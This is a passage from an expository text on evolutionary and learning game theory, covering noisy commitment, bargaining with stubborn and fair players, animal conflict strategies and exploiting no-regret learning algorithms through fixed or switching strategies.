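For outcomes in which players don't randomise, these conclusions survive small changes in visibility. Stable outcomes must still be efficient when players almost always see each other's preferences, and they must still be Nash equilibria when players almost never do. But Dekel and colleagues found that an inefficient strict equilibrium that is stable when players never see each other's preferences may become unstable once they have any chance of seeing them.

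For example, suppose each of two players can help the other, which lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. The only Nash equilibrium is that nobody helps and everyone gets 0. Now add newcomers who help only when they recognise a fellow newcomer, which each does 1% of the time. They lose nothing against the incumbents and gain 0.02 each, on average, whenever two of them meet, which is enough for them to spread.

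In this example recognition is rare but never wrong. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that when the signal is almost uninformative, all strict Nash equilibria are stable, however often players receive it. Suppose that a player looks like a newcomer 51% of the time if it is one and 49% of the time if it isn't, and that newcomers are 1% of the population. A newcomer who helps everyone who looks like one loses about 0.49 per meeting, almost all of it from helping incumbents, and gains less than 0.02. People probably judge character more often from many weak hints than from rare but perfect recognition, and one such hint wouldn't be enough for newcomers to spread.

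### Commitments seen through noise

Models of commitment usually assume that one player moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) studied deliberate commitments, keeping the first assumption but relaxing the second. Even slight noise in what the second player sees was found to eliminate the first mover's advantage.

In the two-firm market, a firm that has committed to 4.29 is tempted to sell 4.02 once its rival has cut back. Suppose the rival sees only a sometimes inaccurate reading of the first firm's quantity and confidently expects 4.29. If the reading is 4.02, the rival treats it as an error and cuts back anyway. The first firm could then sell 4.02 without changing the rival's response, so the rival was wrong to expect 4.29. The same reasoning rules out every quantity except 4, the amount each firm would sell if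 they moved at the same time.

The argument works because the first firm would rather not do what it has committed to. This isn't so in the divide-10 game, where a player who expects a demand of 3 can do no better than demand 7. With noise, a 7–3 split is still a possible equilibrium, but so is 5–5, and moving first no longer determines which one the players reach.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's claim holds only for pure strategies, in which nobody randomises. They proved that his game always has a mixed equilibrium, in which players do randomise, and that this equilibrium is close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. A simplified market with two choices for each firm shows how this works. In each cell the first number is the leader's payoff and the second is the rival's.

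| | Rival cuts back | Rival sells its usual amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leader sells a lot | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader sells its usual amount | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both move at once, the leader earns 1 more by selling its usual amount than by selling a lot, whatever the rival does, so both sell their usual amounts and get 4. If the rival sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader sells a lot and gets 5. Suppose instead that the rival's reading of that choice is right 99% of the time, and that the leader sells a lot 99% of the time and its usual amount otherwise. When the reading is "a lot", the rival cuts back. When it is "usual", the reading is equally likely to be right or wrong, so the rival is indifferent between cutting back and not, and it cuts back 49% of the time. Both of the leader's choices then earn it 4.99, so it has no reason to change the mixture. The rival has a reason to pay attention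 to the reading because the leader sometimes sells its usual amount.

The equilibrium in which both firms get 4 still exists, so we can't tell from theory alone which equilibrium people would play. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000) reports a laboratory test of a game similar to Bagwell's example, in four versions that differed in signal quality. The behaviour of experienced players did not support Bagwell's result.

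Observation can be costly as well as noisy. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a small cost to observe the leader's action, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if it couldn't observe the action at all. A follower that is sure what it would see won't pay to look, and if it won't look, the leader won't keep its commitment. The result doesn't hold in every game. In the game in the table above, suppose looking costs 0.05 and the leader sells a lot 95% of the time. The rival is then willing to look half the time and otherwise cut back without looking, and the leader still gets 5.

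Stubbornness as a trait avoids part of Bagwell's problem, because a truly stubborn player can't secretly do something else. But false alarms create a similar problem when stubborn players are very rare. Suppose flexible players read their opponent's type correctly 99% of the time, whichever type it is. A flexible player should give way only if the probability that its opponent is stubborn is at least 40%. If fewer than about 1 player in 150 is stubborn, more than 60% of alarms are false, so flexible players do better by ignoring them all, and stubborn players get 0. If readings are wrong 10% of the time, stubborn players must make up about 7% of the population before flexible players should act on an alarm. The threshold of 5/7 leaves out the effect of false alarms, because it assumes that flexible players never mistake each other for stubborn ones.

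### Showing more bias than one has

People can't see a disposition, so they have to infer it from how someone looks and behaves. If anyone could fake the signs without any disadvantage, a player would do best to look biased while acting on its real payoff, and its opponents would learn to ignore the signs. Heifetz and colleagues therefore consider signs where faking puts the faker at a disadvantage, citing Robert Frank's argument about the blush that follows a lie. A person who could control such automatic reactions might lie undetected, but might also react more slowly to predators and enemies.

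In their extension each firm has a true bias $\tau$ and displays a bias $m$, and a mismatch costs it $c(\tau - m)^2$, where $c$ measures how hard faking is. Rivals see only the display and learn what it usually implies. Selection acts on both quantities, and the population converges on

$$\hat m = \frac{2(1+4c)\,b^2\alpha}{2(4+2b-b^2)(1+4c)-b^3}, \qquad \hat\tau = \frac{4c}{1+4c}\,\hat m$$

With $\alpha = 10$ and $b = 0.5$, firms display a bias of about 0.53 whether faking is easy or hard. Their true bias is 0.51 when faking is hard ($c = 10$), 0.42 when $c = 1$ and 0.15 when faking is easy ($c = 0.1$). Firms exaggerate, much as players do in the simulations by Li and colleagues, but in the long run they don't mislead anyone. When $c = 0.1$, a rival that sees a bias of 0.53 correctly infers a true bias of 0.15 and responds to that. Each firm still has to keep up the display, at a cost of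 about 0.01 per meeting, because a firm that displayed less would seem less biased than it is.

Less of the real bias survives when the bias is easier to fake. The model takes the ease of faking as given, though it depends on the trait and the setting.

### Rivals who ignore what they see

A rival may also see a bias and not respond to it. DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that most such models rule this out by assuming that players always best-respond, given their own preferences and what they know of the other's. They add strategies that always take the same action, and assume that opponents know the action in advance. They use the version of the two-firm market in which firms care about each other's profit.

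In that market at $b = 0.5$, selection among flexible players leads to a population of mildly spiteful firms that sell 4.17 and earn 15.63 each. A newcomer that always sells 4.17, whoever it meets, earns the same, so selection doesn't remove it. Firms that always sell 4 also earn the same as realists. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that with fixed-action strategies included, both the spiteful population and the one that always sells 4 are neutrally stable, which means some newcomers can match the incumbents but none can beat them. No strategy is evolutionarily stable.

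The tie breaks if working out a best response to each opponent takes even a little effort. Firms that always sell 4.17 save that effort, so they can displace the spiteful firms. But 4.17 isn't the best response to itself, and a firm that always sells 3.96 does better among such sellers, earning 15.67. However small the effort, always selling 4 is the only strategy that is a best response to itself, and it is evolutionarily stable. The surviving firms never change their output, but they gain nothing from this because their opponents don't adjust to them.

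The same cost works against the secret handshake. A mimic has to identify each opponent and choose its behaviour accordingly, which DiGiovanni and colleagues argue is more complex than either a habit or ordinary best response. Among firms that always sell 4, a mimic earns 16 minus its extra cost, less than the incumbents earn. This protects the incumbents only against small groups of mimics. Two mimics that meet earn 0.67 more each than the incumbents do, so if the extra cost were 0.01, mimics would earn more on average once they made up more than about 1.5% of the population.

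Habits reduce a player's payoff more when it faces many different games. In a further version of the model, each distinct action a strategy stores reduces its payoff by a fixed amount. A player with preferences has one deduction for storing them, plus a small one for thinking, and applies them to every game. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten players over 30 rounds with two games. In most rounds a player switched to the best response to a randomly chosen opponent, and occasionally it switched to a random strategy.

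In one set of runs, the first game involved almost no interaction, while the second ranged from one where players' actions strongly harm each other to one where they strongly help. The population became spiteful when the harm was strong and altruistic when the help was strong. When the harm or help was weak, the surviving preferences gave almost no weight to the other player's payoff, and in one case a single fixed action did best.

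In another set of runs, players faced a harmful game and an equally strong helpful one in varying proportions. When storing actions carried no penalty, most populations ended up playing the ordinary Nash equilibrium in both games, with almost the lowest total payoffs of any run. A penalty of 0.0015 per stored action was enough to let biased preferences take over every population. Total payoffs were then highest when up to 70% of the games were harmful, but almost at their lowest when 90% were.

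These simulations show that complexity costs can restore biased preferences, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. DiGiovanni and colleagues set the cost of each stored action at about the lowest level that reliably produced the result, which was at least 100 times the cost of thinking. They acknowledge that this ratio may look unrealistically large, but argue that a player works out how to reason only once and has to learn a new habit for every situation. The cost of each stored action, 0.001, is small compared with the stakes, at about 0.4% of what a player earns in the game with almost no interaction.

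They also assume that every player knows everyone else's preferences, which they call a substantive assumption because players often have an incentive to send deceptive signals. They justify it by arguing that players who meet repeatedly and update their beliefs as probability theory requires will, under certain conditions, come to know each other's preferences. This learning would not help a stubborn player who meets each counterpart only once.

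## The case that only moderate firmness survives

Stubborn players don't take over even when every player can see every other player's type. In the divide-10 game, as the previous section showed, players who always demand 7 then settle at 40% of the population. A stubborn player gets 7 from the 60% who are flexible and nothing from the rest, an average of 4.2. A flexible player gets 5 from its own kind and 3 from a stubborn player, which also averages 4.2. An all-flexible population would average 5, but here two stubborn players face each other in 16% of meetings and both get nothing.

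This limits how many stubborn players there are, but not how much they demand. If stubborn players demand $d$, their share of the population settles at $(d-5)/5$. When they demand 6, their share reaches 20% and everyone averages 4.8. When they demand 9, it reaches 80% and everyone averages 1.8. Greedier players also displace less greedy ones. In the population where 40% demand 7, a newcomer who demands 9 gets it from the 60% who are flexible, and so averages 5.4 while everyone else averages 4.2. In the earlier sale example, toughness stopped at a moderate level because tougher buyers missed more deals. Here flexible players accept any demand below 10, so demanding more loses no extra deals unless some players refuse large demands.

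### Players who insist on half

Ellingsen includes players who do refuse. His obstinate players can have any fixed demand, and some of them, the fair players, always demand exactly half. A fair player gets 5 from another fair player and 5 from a flexible one. If it meets someone who demands 7, both get nothing.

Suppose a share $f$ of the population is fair and the rest are flexible. Every meeting ends in an even split of 10. A newcomer who demands 7 gets it only from the flexible players and averages $7(1-f)$, which is less than 5 if fair players make up more than 2/7 of the population, or about 29%. To keep out a newcomer who demands 9, they must make up more than 44%. A flexible player who gets nothing either way might even concede all 10 to a newcomer who demands it. That newcomer would average $10(1-f)$, so fair players would have to make up more than half of the population to keep it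 out. Newcomers who demand less than 5 get less than 5.

Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm*, give the same condition in their account of Ellingsen's theorem. The neutrally stable populations are those in which more than half the players demand exactly half and the rest are flexible. No population is strictly evolutionarily stable, because players who demand half and flexible players earn the same when no other types are present.

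The firm players who survive in this model are therefore moderate, and they get no more than 5 by being firm. That is the most that two players with the same fixed demand can both get. Players who always demand 6 would get nothing from one another.

But a fair player loses by refusing unequal splits. Against someone who demands 7, a flexible player gets 3 and a fair player gets nothing. Against someone who demands only 3, a flexible player takes 7 while a fair player still asks for 5. No opponent gives a fair player more than it gives a flexible one, so whenever a few unusual players appear, the flexible players tend to gain on the fair ones. Fair players benefit everyone by keeping greedy players out, but only the fair players get less as a result.

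### When the size of the pie varies

Ellingsen's second result is that in a sufficiently noisy environment, flexible players persist alongside greedy obstinate ones and some negotiations fail. An example much simpler than his model shows how this can happen. Suppose the amount to divide is 8 in half of all meetings and 12 in the other half. Flexible players see the amount and adapt to it, while obstinate players always make the same demand.

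Two fair players now get nothing when there is 8 to divide and 5 each when there is 12, an average of 2.5. A flexible player who meets a fair one takes the remaining 3 or 7, an average of 5. Flexible players also average 5 with each other, so they displace the fair players. A more cautious player who always demanded 4 would always reach agreement but average only 4.

Once the fair players are gone, nobody refuses a greedy demand. A player who always demands 8 gets it from every flexible player, leaving them 0 or 4. A demand of 9 would do worse because it fails whenever there is only 8 to divide, so uncertainty about the amount limits greed, though at a high level. Players who demand 8 grow to 60% of the population, everyone averages 3.2, and 36% of meetings end without a deal.

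In the example, even a slight variation in the pie would give flexible players an edge over fair ones, because flexible players see the amount before they speak. Ellingsen's model is more favourable to fair players. *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining* (Khan, 2018) summarises it as finding that, with some variation in the pie, a stable population contains only fair players. Flexible players need more variation than that to survive.

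### How an even split breaks down

A stability theorem covers small disturbances that happen one at a time. Dawid and Dermietzel simulated continual disturbances. They had 100 players meet in random pairs for 50,000 periods. Each player either had a fixed whole-number demand from 0 to 10 or was flexible. Players occasionally updated by copying someone who had done well, but 1% of the time an updating player picked a strategy at random instead. If two demands came to less than 10, the players divided the whole pie in proportion to their demands.

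When Dawid and Dermietzel left out the flexible strategy, almost everyone soon demanded 5, the even split, and kept doing so under every copying rule. When they included it, the even split was much less secure. In one typical run, it lasted more than 20,000 periods and then collapsed. For almost 10,000 periods after that, players demanded far more than half and often got nothing. Then the even split returned and lasted until the end of the run.

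The collapse happened because the fair players' position was weak. Shortly before period 20,000, a few players had become flexible by chance. Flexible players then gained an advantage from a short-lived group who demanded only 2, and became a substantial part of the population. Demands changed little, since fair and flexible players still split evenly. Around period 23,000, some players began by chance to demand all 10. The many flexible players gave in to them, and others copied their success. Soon nobody was left who would give in, and the average payoff fell almost to zero.

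The population recovered only after repeated collapses. Some players came to demand more than 5 and others came to demand exactly the remainder, which made flexibility profitable again. Flexible players then allowed greedy ones to return, and the population collapsed again. This cycle continued until fair players happened to become common enough to persist.

The even split could return in this run partly because the collapse was so complete. If nobody could demand more than 9, the population could instead settle at 80% demanding 9 and 20% flexible, with an average payoff of 1.8. A single fair player entering that population would average 1, and a player making any other fixed demand would also average less than 1.8, so fair players could return only if a large group appeared at once.

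How much demands differed from an even split depended on how players copied each other. The table gives the average difference over 20 runs, rescaled to a pie of 10, so an even split is 5. Players either all updated at the same time or each updated at random times.

| How often players updated | Copy the best of 5 | Copy the best of 30 | Copy the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together, every 50 periods | 2.19 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
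| Together, every 5 periods | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| At random, every 50 periods on average | 1.56 | 1.69 | 0.83 |
| At random, every 5 periods on average | 1.31 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

Players who could see more of the others' results mostly stayed closer to the even split. In the top row, the average payoff, out of a possible 5, was 4.6 when players copied the best of 100 and 2.97 when they copied the best of 5. Comparing runs, Dawid and Dermietzel found more breakdowns when players copied the best of the whole population, but the breakdowns were much shorter. Everyone switched quickly to whatever worked, so the population returned to the even split sooner.

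An earlier simulation by Carpenter, as Dawid and Dermietzel describe it, stayed close to the theory. With 1,000 players and no random changes of strategy, it reached an even split if there were enough fair players to begin with. The two simulations are compatible because Ellingsen's result holds while fair players are a majority, but nothing in his model restores that majority when chance slowly reduces it. Chance has more effect among 100 players than among 1,000, although Dawid and Dermietzel report that varying the population size within a sensible range doesn't change their findings. They argue that 50,000 periods is not too long to matter because people bargain often, but at one meeting a day the long breakdown would still last about 27 years.

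### Fighters that hit back

Biologists studying animal fights came to a similar view of moderate firmness. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, which introduced the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals so often hold back. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer don't attack an opponent that has turned its unprotected side. The usual explanation was that restraint benefits the species, but Maynard Smith and Price asked whether it could benefit the individual.

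In the computer model, two equally strong animals take turns. At each turn an animal can fight conventionally, fight dangerously or retreat. A dangerous move seriously injures the opponent 10% of the time. An animal gains 60 points for winning, loses 100 for a serious injury and loses 2 for a scratch. An uninjured animal also gains up to 20 points for a short contest. Each animal follows one of five strategies.

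- A mouse never fights dangerously and retreats as soon as its opponent does.
- A hawk always fights dangerously until it is badly hurt or its opponent retreats.
- A bully fights dangerously at first, but backs down if the opponent keeps fighting dangerously.
- A retaliator fights conventionally and answers a dangerous move with a dangerous move.
- A prober-retaliator behaves like a retaliator but occasionally tries a dangerous move. It continues if the opponent doesn't hit back and stops if it does.

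Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing. The table gives the average payoff to the strategy at the top of each column against the opponent in each row.

| Opponent | Mouse earns | Hawk earns | Bully earns | Retaliator earns | Prober-retaliator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against a mouse | 29.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
| Against a hawk | 19.5 | −19.5 | 4.9 | −22.3 | −20.1 |
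| Against a bully | 19.5 | 74.6 | 41.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| Against a retaliator | 29.0 | −18.1 | 11.9 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| Against a prober-retaliator | 17.2 | −18.9 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 21.9 |

Each row shows which strategies would do well in a population made up almost entirely of the named opponent. Hawks do very well among mice but lose 19.5 per contest against other hawks, while a mouse would gain 19.5 against a hawk by running away. Among retaliators, a hawk loses 18.1 per contest, while retaliators gain 29 against each other. No newcomer to a population of retaliators does better than they do, although a mouse does equally well. Prober-retaliators are almost stable, because only a retaliator does better among them, by 1.2.

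Always escalating therefore fails against opponents who retaliate, even though retaliating harms them too. A retaliator loses 22.3 against a hawk, slightly more than another hawk would. Like a fair player's refusal, retaliation is worthwhile only because it keeps hawks rare.

Maynard Smith and Price concluded that a population would come to consist mainly of retaliators or prober-retaliators, but that doesn't follow for every starting point. By the payoffs in their table, a population of 58% hawks and 42% bullies is also stable. Both types average 20.4, while a mouse would earn 19.5, a prober-retaliator 13.6 and a retaliator 11.4, so none of these three could spread from small numbers. Bullies give hawks easy wins, and a lone retaliator loses too much to the hawks.

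Even a population of retaliators can be invaded. *Selfregulation of behaviour in animal societies* (Schuster, Sigmund, Hofbauer and colleagues, 1981) analyses the same five strategies with simpler, more general payoffs. When the prize is worth more than the time spent fighting for it, retaliators win. But mice and retaliators behave identically as long as nobody escalates, so the share of mice can drift upwards by chance. With enough mice, the other strategies can invade and start a cycle that may lead back to retaliators. In Maynard Smith and Price's table, prober-retaliators can invade once mice exceed 7%, bullies at about 25% and hawks at 48%. When the prize is worth less than the time, Schuster and colleagues find that a mixture of bullies and retaliators is stable and doesn't drift.

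Either of two changes to the rules would make always escalating the stable strategy. If a dangerous move injured the opponent 90% of the time, the animal that struck first would usually win, and its injured opponent could do little to retaliate. If retreating unhurt were as bad as a serious injury, an animal would have no reason to retreat. Maynard Smith and Price compare this second case to a species in which each animal fights only once and its whole reproductive success depends on that fight. They also suggest that recklessness might be an advantage if others could recognise it and nobody could fake it, as when elephants avoid a bull in musth, a periodic state in which a dark fluid runs down its face.

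### When extreme demands survive

Tough players survive in the two-stage demand game of *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, and they may waste almost all the surplus. Their survival counts against the idea that only moderate firmness lasts. Poulsen (2003), in *On Efficiency, Tie Breaking Rules and Role Assignment Procedures in Evolutionary Bargaining*, traces the waste to meetings in which both players have the same role. Some surplus is lost under any procedure for assigning roles, as long as such meetings sometimes happen.

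A simplified game shows why. Two players divide 10. In 60% of meetings, one player names a demand and the other, having heard it, takes what is left. In the other 40%, both name their demands at once, and if the demands total more than 10, they clash and get nothing. If everyone demands 9, a player speaks first in 30% of its meetings and gets 9, speaks second in 30% and gets 1, and clashes in the remaining 40%, for an average of 3. A newcomer who demands 5 averages 1.8, because it clashes just as often and gets less when it speaks first. A newcomer who demands 1 never clashes but gets only 1 each time.

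So everyone goes on demanding 9 while 40% of the surplus is lost. They would keep doing so until players spoke at once in 80% of meetings, and if demands could be in tenths, a demand for 9.9 would survive up to 98%. Poulsen also found that the outcome can depend crucially on the tie-breaking rule, which determines what a player does when indifferent. A player who hears a demand for all 10 gets nothing either way, so demanding 10 yields more than demanding 9 if that player accepts, and nothing if they refuse.

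Extreme demands survive in this game but won't necessarily arise. If everyone demands 5, each player averages 5, and a newcomer who demands 9 averages only 4.2. Which demand prevails depends on which one is common at the start. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, tough players die out unless proposers can see that they are tough.

### Going by past demands

Ellingsen assumes that flexible players recognise whom they face. Khan makes a much weaker assumption. Each player responds by a fixed rule to a random sample of the previous round's demands, or sometimes copies players who share its rule or repeats its last demand. The only restriction on the rule is that if every demand in the sample was $x$, the player demands either $x$ or the remainder. This allows imitation, best response, and rules based on guessing how others will respond.

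Khan shows that no population of such players is strictly stable, and that an even split is the only neutrally stable outcome. The reason is easiest to see when everyone makes the same demand. If everyone demands 4, a newcomer whose rule is to ask for the remainder gets 6 every time. If everyone demands 6, nobody gets anything, and a newcomer who demands 4 gets 4. If everyone demands 5, every rule, whether copying the others or asking for the remainder, leads to a demand of 5, so no newcomer can do better.

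Khan finds that a population with several rules can be stable only if each player makes the same demand whatever sample they draw. In a stable population, players who respond to the past therefore behave as if their demands were fixed. Khan cites a 1994 argument by Skyrms that a population of only fixed demanders can also settle on a mixture, such as some players who demand 3 and others who demand 7, but that random shocks tend to move it to an even split.

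Khan's result depends partly on which newcomers he allows. He requires them to respond to the past, which excludes a player who always demands 7. In a population where everyone demands 5, such a player would get nothing at first. But its demands would appear in other players' samples, and some of those players might start demanding 3, because Khan doesn't limit how a rule responds to a mixed sample.

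## Playing against a counterpart that learns from past play

In most of the models so far, the rival already knows whom it faces. A rival that starts out ignorant can learn from how the other player behaves, but in the divide-10 game this learning lets a stubborn player exploit it. Suppose a flexible player expects an even split and demands 5 from a stranger who always demands 7. Both get nothing in the first round, and from the second round on the flexible player demands 3. Over $T$ rounds the stubborn player earns $7(T-1)$, while two flexible players facing each other would earn $5T$ each. The stubborn player has earned less than they would have after three rounds (14 against 15) but more from the fourth round on (21 against 20). After ten rounds it has 63, compared with 50 for each of two flexible players, and the player who learned has 27.

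If the flexible player gives way after one clash, it does so in a share $(T-1)/T$ of the $T$ rounds, and a stubborn player who demands 7 gains when that share exceeds 5/7. The same threshold applied earlier to the probability of recognising a stubborn player on sight, so remembering one clash can have the same effect as seeing the player's type. A stubborn player who demands 9 comes out ahead from the third round, and one who demands 6 only from the seventh. If the flexible player takes $k$ clashes to give way, a stubborn player who demands 7 needs more than $3.5k$ rounds to come out ahead. If the meetings go on indefinitely but each counts for less than the one before, demanding 7 is worthwhile after one clash when the discount factor is above 5/7.

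All of this requires the same two players to keep meeting. If partners are new each time and nobody keeps records, each partner clashes with the stubborn player once and then meets someone else, who is probably flexible. The stubborn player gets nothing in any round. Its partners learn something about the population, but they won't demand 3 from strangers unless they conclude that stubborn players make up more than 40% of the population, the threshold worked out earlier. A public record of past demands would restore the advantage, because only the first partner would clash with the stubborn player.

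### Learning without regret

Real learners don't all concede after exactly one clash. To cover many kinds of learner at once, computer scientists measure regret. After $n$ rounds it is

$$\frac{B - L}{n}$$

where $L$ is the learner's total payoff and $B$ is the total it would have had from playing the best single action in every round. Suppose a learner faces a steady demand of 7, demands 5 twice and then demands 3 four times. It earns 12, and demanding 3 throughout would have earned 18, so its regret is 1 per round. If it goes on demanding 3 until round 60, its regret falls to 0.1. A no-regret learner is one whose regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on, whatever the other side does.

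The obvious rule of playing whichever action has the best total so far fails this test. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a sequence in which the rule picks the wrong action out of two every time and earns nothing, although sticking with either action would have earned something about half the time. Any rule that doesn't randomise has the same weakness, because an opponent who can predict the next choice can make it a bad one.

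Exponential weights is a standard rule that passes this test. It gives every action a weight, raises the weight when the action does well, and picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. In Hartline's four-round example, a weight doubles whenever its action pays 1.

| Round | Action that pays 1 | Weights of the two actions | Chance of picking the paying action |
|---|---|---|---|
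| 1 | First | 1 and 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | First | 2 and 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | Second | 4 and 1 | 1/5 |
| 4 | Second | 4 and 2 | 1/3 |

The learner earns 1.7 on average. Playing either action in every round would have earned 2, so the regret is 0.075 per round. The learner does poorly in the third round because it is still relying on the first two.

Suppose a learner of this kind chooses between demanding 3 and demanding 5 against a player who always demands 7. The learner's weight on each demand doubles for every 5 points that demand would have earned. It starts out equally likely to make either demand, and by the sixth round it has an 89% chance of demanding 3. In that round the stubborn player's total moves ahead, averaging about 30.1 points compared with the 30 it would have earned by demanding 5 every time.

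A learner that expects a long game should adjust more slowly, so that a short run of luck doesn't mislead it. At the speed Hartline recommends for 1,000 rounds, the two players clash about 45 times. At the speed for 100,000 rounds, they clash about 440 times, less than half a percent of the rounds.

### Why a fixed demand works on all of them

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a player can earn about its commitment payoff per round against any no-regret learner by playing its commitment strategy in every round. The proof uses only the learner's regret. If the player always demands 7, the learner loses 3 each time it refuses, compared with always demanding 3. If the learner's total regret after $n$ rounds is $R$, it refused at most $R/3$ times on average. Since $R/n$ shrinks to zero, so does the share of refusals.

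The learner takes longer to learn to accept a greedier demand. It loses only 1 by refusing a demand of 9, so it can refuse three times as often as with a demand of 7 for the same regret. The learner that clashed 45 times in 1,000 rounds with a demand of 7 would clash about 134 times with a demand of 9 if its choice were between 1 and 5. The greedier player still earns more, about 7,800 against 6,700. The learner would learn nothing from a demand for all 10, because every reply to it earns zero. Deng and colleagues deal with ties like this by assuming that none of the learner's actions is pointless and having the committed player change its strategy slightly, so that the reply it wants is strictly the best for the learner.

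The theorem guarantees a stubborn player only the payoff from the action it sticks to. A player who always demands 7 gets about 7 and never learns that 9 was available. The cautiously optimistic firm described earlier does better because its quantity, 4.28, is almost exactly the commitment quantity of 4.29.

Against a learner with a long memory, a player who has been stubborn from the first round also has a large advantage over one who becomes stubborn later. Suppose two players have split 10 evenly for 1,000 rounds and one of them then begins to demand 7. The other chooses whichever demand would have earned more in total over all past rounds, and those totals are 5,000 for demanding 5 and 3,000 for demanding 3. Each clash adds 3 to the second total and nothing to the first, so the learner gives way after 667 clashes. The firm player matches what an even split would have earned only about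 2,335 rounds after it first demanded 7. A learner that remembered only the last ten rounds would give way after five clashes at most.

For the same reason, a player who doesn't know the other side's payoffs may be slow to find the best commitment by experiment. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) gives a game in which this takes a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of actions, if the learner chooses by average past payoffs.

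The guarantee weakens with more than one learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which two learners leave the committed player with less than its commitment payoff. Commitment theory assumes that the other two players settle into a Nash equilibrium once they see the commitment, but no-regret learners may instead end up coordinating their actions in ways that hurt the committed player. Deng and colleagues also count every round equally, so their result is of little use to a player who needs the money soon.

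### Changing behaviour midway

Against some learners, a player can earn more than its commitment payoff, but only by changing its behaviour. Deng and colleagues show this with the following game, where 0.1 replaces their very small number. Each cell lists the row player's payoff, then the learner's.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
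| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The row player's commitment payoff is 0. If it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the row player loses 2. If it commits to playing Top at least half the time, the row player gets at most 0 whatever the learner plays.

Suppose instead that the row player plays Top for 50 rounds and then Bottom for 50. The learner starts with Left and always plays the action with the best total so far. It stays with Left for the first half, and the row player earns nothing. The totals are then 5 for Left, −50 for Middle and 0 for Right. Five rounds of Bottom bring Left down to 0, and the learner moves to Right. Middle would now earn the learner more than Right in every round, but its total is still −45 and rises by only 1 a round, so it doesn't catch up until the game is over. The row player collects 2 in each of the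 last 45 rounds by playing Bottom against Right, for a total of 90, or 0.9 per round. The gain approaches 1 per round as the 0.1 shrinks.

The learner earns 0 in total. Playing Middle throughout would also have earned 0, as would playing Right throughout, so the learner has no regret, even though it played the wrong reply for almost half the game. Exponential weights shifts more gradually, but over a long game it can be exploited in the same way. Deng and colleagues prove this for every mean-based learner, meaning one that seldom plays an action whose total past payoff is well below that of the best action.

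Swap regret is a stricter standard that shows the mistake. It compares what the learner earned in the rounds when it played a given action with what another action would have earned in those rounds. Middle would have earned 45 in the 45 rounds of Right, so the learner's swap regret is 0.45 per round. A no-swap-regret learner is one whose swap regret shrinks to zero. Hartline explains that such a learner in effect starts a fresh tally when it moves to Right. Middle leads that tally almost at once, so the learner moves on to Middle and the row player loses 2 a round.

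Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, no player can average more than its commitment payoff per round against a no-swap-regret learner. Right, for example, must be about the best reply to the row player's average behaviour in the rounds when the learner plays Right. The row player could have committed to that average behaviour from the start and obtained the same reply, so it can't have averaged more than its commitment payoff in those rounds. The same holds for the learner's other actions.

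The limit can take a long time to take effect. Hartline gives a game with a commitment payoff of 0 in which two actions give the learner nearly the same payoff. If choosing the worse one lowers its payoff by 0.01, a swap regret of only 0.005 per round lets the other player earn 0.5. In games where players have private information, the limit requires a stronger condition than no-swap-regret.

Switching also gains nothing in the long run if the learner has only two actions, or if one side's gain is always the other's loss. In the divide-10 game it can't gain much either, because the commitment payoff is already 9 of the 10.

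A truly stubborn player cannot get any of these extra gains. In the game above, a player who always plays Top earns 0, and one who always plays Bottom earns −2. To earn 90, the row player has to build up a record of play and then depart from it.

### How hard it is to find the best sequence

Switching halfway through was easy to work out in a game with two rows and three columns. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem for learners whose next action depends only on how often the other side has played each of its actions. It defines the deception bonus as how much higher the payoff is from the best sequence of actions than from the best fixed strategy. A fixed strategy may randomise, but its odds are publicly known.

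In one of their games, the row player wins 1 if the two players choose different sides of a coin and loses 1 if they match. The learner also has a safe option that pays it a tiny amount. If the row player alternates between the sides, it has played both equally often after every second round, and the learner then plays safe. In the other rounds, the learner bets on the side played more often, and the row player plays the opposite side and wins 1. The best fixed strategy earns 0. Ahmadi and colleagues show that the bonus over the best fixed strategy can be arbitrarily large when payoffs have no limit. It is zero when the learner has one action that is best whatever the row player does.

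For small games, a computer can find the best sequence exactly. With three actions on each side and 100 rounds, an exact method takes on the order of 27 million steps. The number of steps grows quickly with the number of actions, and Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no fast method for solving it. Even getting within a constant factor of the best payoff is NP-hard against a learner that plays the action with the highest total payoff so far.

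Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove a similar result for mean-based learners, including exponential weights. Their planner knows both players' payoffs and the learner's exact rule. Unless P = NP, no fast method, even a randomised one, can guarantee the planner a payoff within a certain fixed amount per round of what the best sequence of actions would earn. The games in their proof extend the strategy from the previous section, in which the planner makes one of the learner's actions attractive and then exploits the learner while it is still playing that action. The planner can do this with many different actions, but some pairs conflict, and preparing both actions in such a pair makes the learner switch to something else. To earn the most, the planner has to find a large set of actions with no conflicts among them, which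 is a classic hard problem.

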